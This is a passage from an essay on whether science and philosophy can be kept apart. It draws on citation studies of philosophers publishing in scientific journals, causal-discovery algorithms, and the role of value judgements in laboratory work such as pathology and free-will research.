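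Pradeu, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *Philosophy in Science*, looked for philosophers who try to solve scientific problems themselves. They excluded professional scientists and took the 100 philosophers whom other authors cited most in the same kind of journal. Of these, 78 had published at least one article in a scientific journal and 29 had published at least five. But they averaged only 4.25 such articles, compared with 14.5 in philosophy of science.

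The researchers also found 101 philosophers who had published at least five articles in scientific journals. Most were not among the 100 most cited. On average, they had published slightly more in scientific journals (11.5 articles) than in philosophy of science (10.2). About a quarter of the citations to their philosophical articles came from scientists, compared with about 15% for other philosophers. So a minority of philosophers do work that scientific journals accept and scientists notice. The figures don't show how much of this work taught scientists anything. Pradeu and colleagues treat explicit recognition by scientists as a separate, harder test.

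Maurice objects that the tools these philosophers use, such as careful analysis of concepts, belong to any rational activity. On this view, the philosophers are doing science or studying it, rather than doing philosophy. That may be a reasonable way to use the words, but like Russell's rule, it settles the question by definition, because no analysis that helped scientists could then count as philosophy.

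A single useful method can also matter more than many citations. In *Philosophers Push Back*, Horgan prints an email in which the philosopher Bruce Glymour lists discoveries he credits to philosophers. One example is the work of Peter Spirtes and others on computer programs that look for causes in data, which have produced results in genetics and neuroscience.

If two things are unrelated in general but related among the cases where a third thing happens, they may both be causes of the third. For example, dead batteries and empty fuel tanks usually have nothing to do with each other, but if your car won't start and the tank is full, a dead battery becomes more likely. A program can search for patterns like this among thousands of variables. To develop such programs, people had to work out what causal claims imply about data, which is a conceptual question. Researchers now use the answer to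 make empirical discoveries.

### Can the division of labour survive?

One useful program is enough to refute the separation claim. But a defender of the division thesis can give up that claim and still say that scientists and philosophers have different jobs. The value judgements in Rudner's argument could fit that division. A legislature could decide how bad it is to excuse someone wrongly and then tell expert witnesses to use a threshold of 0.9, so that the neuroscientist would only have to estimate p.

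This arrangement would work well where people can foresee the decisions experts will face. But no legislature could have given the pathologists instructions for every ambiguous growth in a rat's liver. They had to use their own judgement, so they would have done better to consider the consequences of error than to pretend there were none.

Even then, the pathologists did not answer a normative question by looking through a microscope, or use their values to determine whether a growth was cancerous. Douglas accepts Carl Hempel's older point that a value judgement is not evidence for a hypothesis. So empirical and normative questions are still different, but both arise inside the laboratory.

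De Haro makes a similar point about the slogan that scientists ask how and philosophers ask why. He thinks it is roughly true of established subjects such as classical mechanics, where physicists long ago settled the questions they needed to or stopped asking them. It is much less true when a new theory is taking shape. For example, the founders of quantum mechanics had to consider what a measurement is before they could say how precisely anyone can measure a particle.

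Research on free will still depends on philosophy and values. Someone who measures how fast a signal travels along a frog's nerve may never need philosophy, but a neuroscientist who wants to find out whether offenders could have controlled what they did needs an account of control before she designs the experiment. Before she tells a court what she found, she also needs to judge whether it would be worse to conclude wrongly that they had control or that they didn't.
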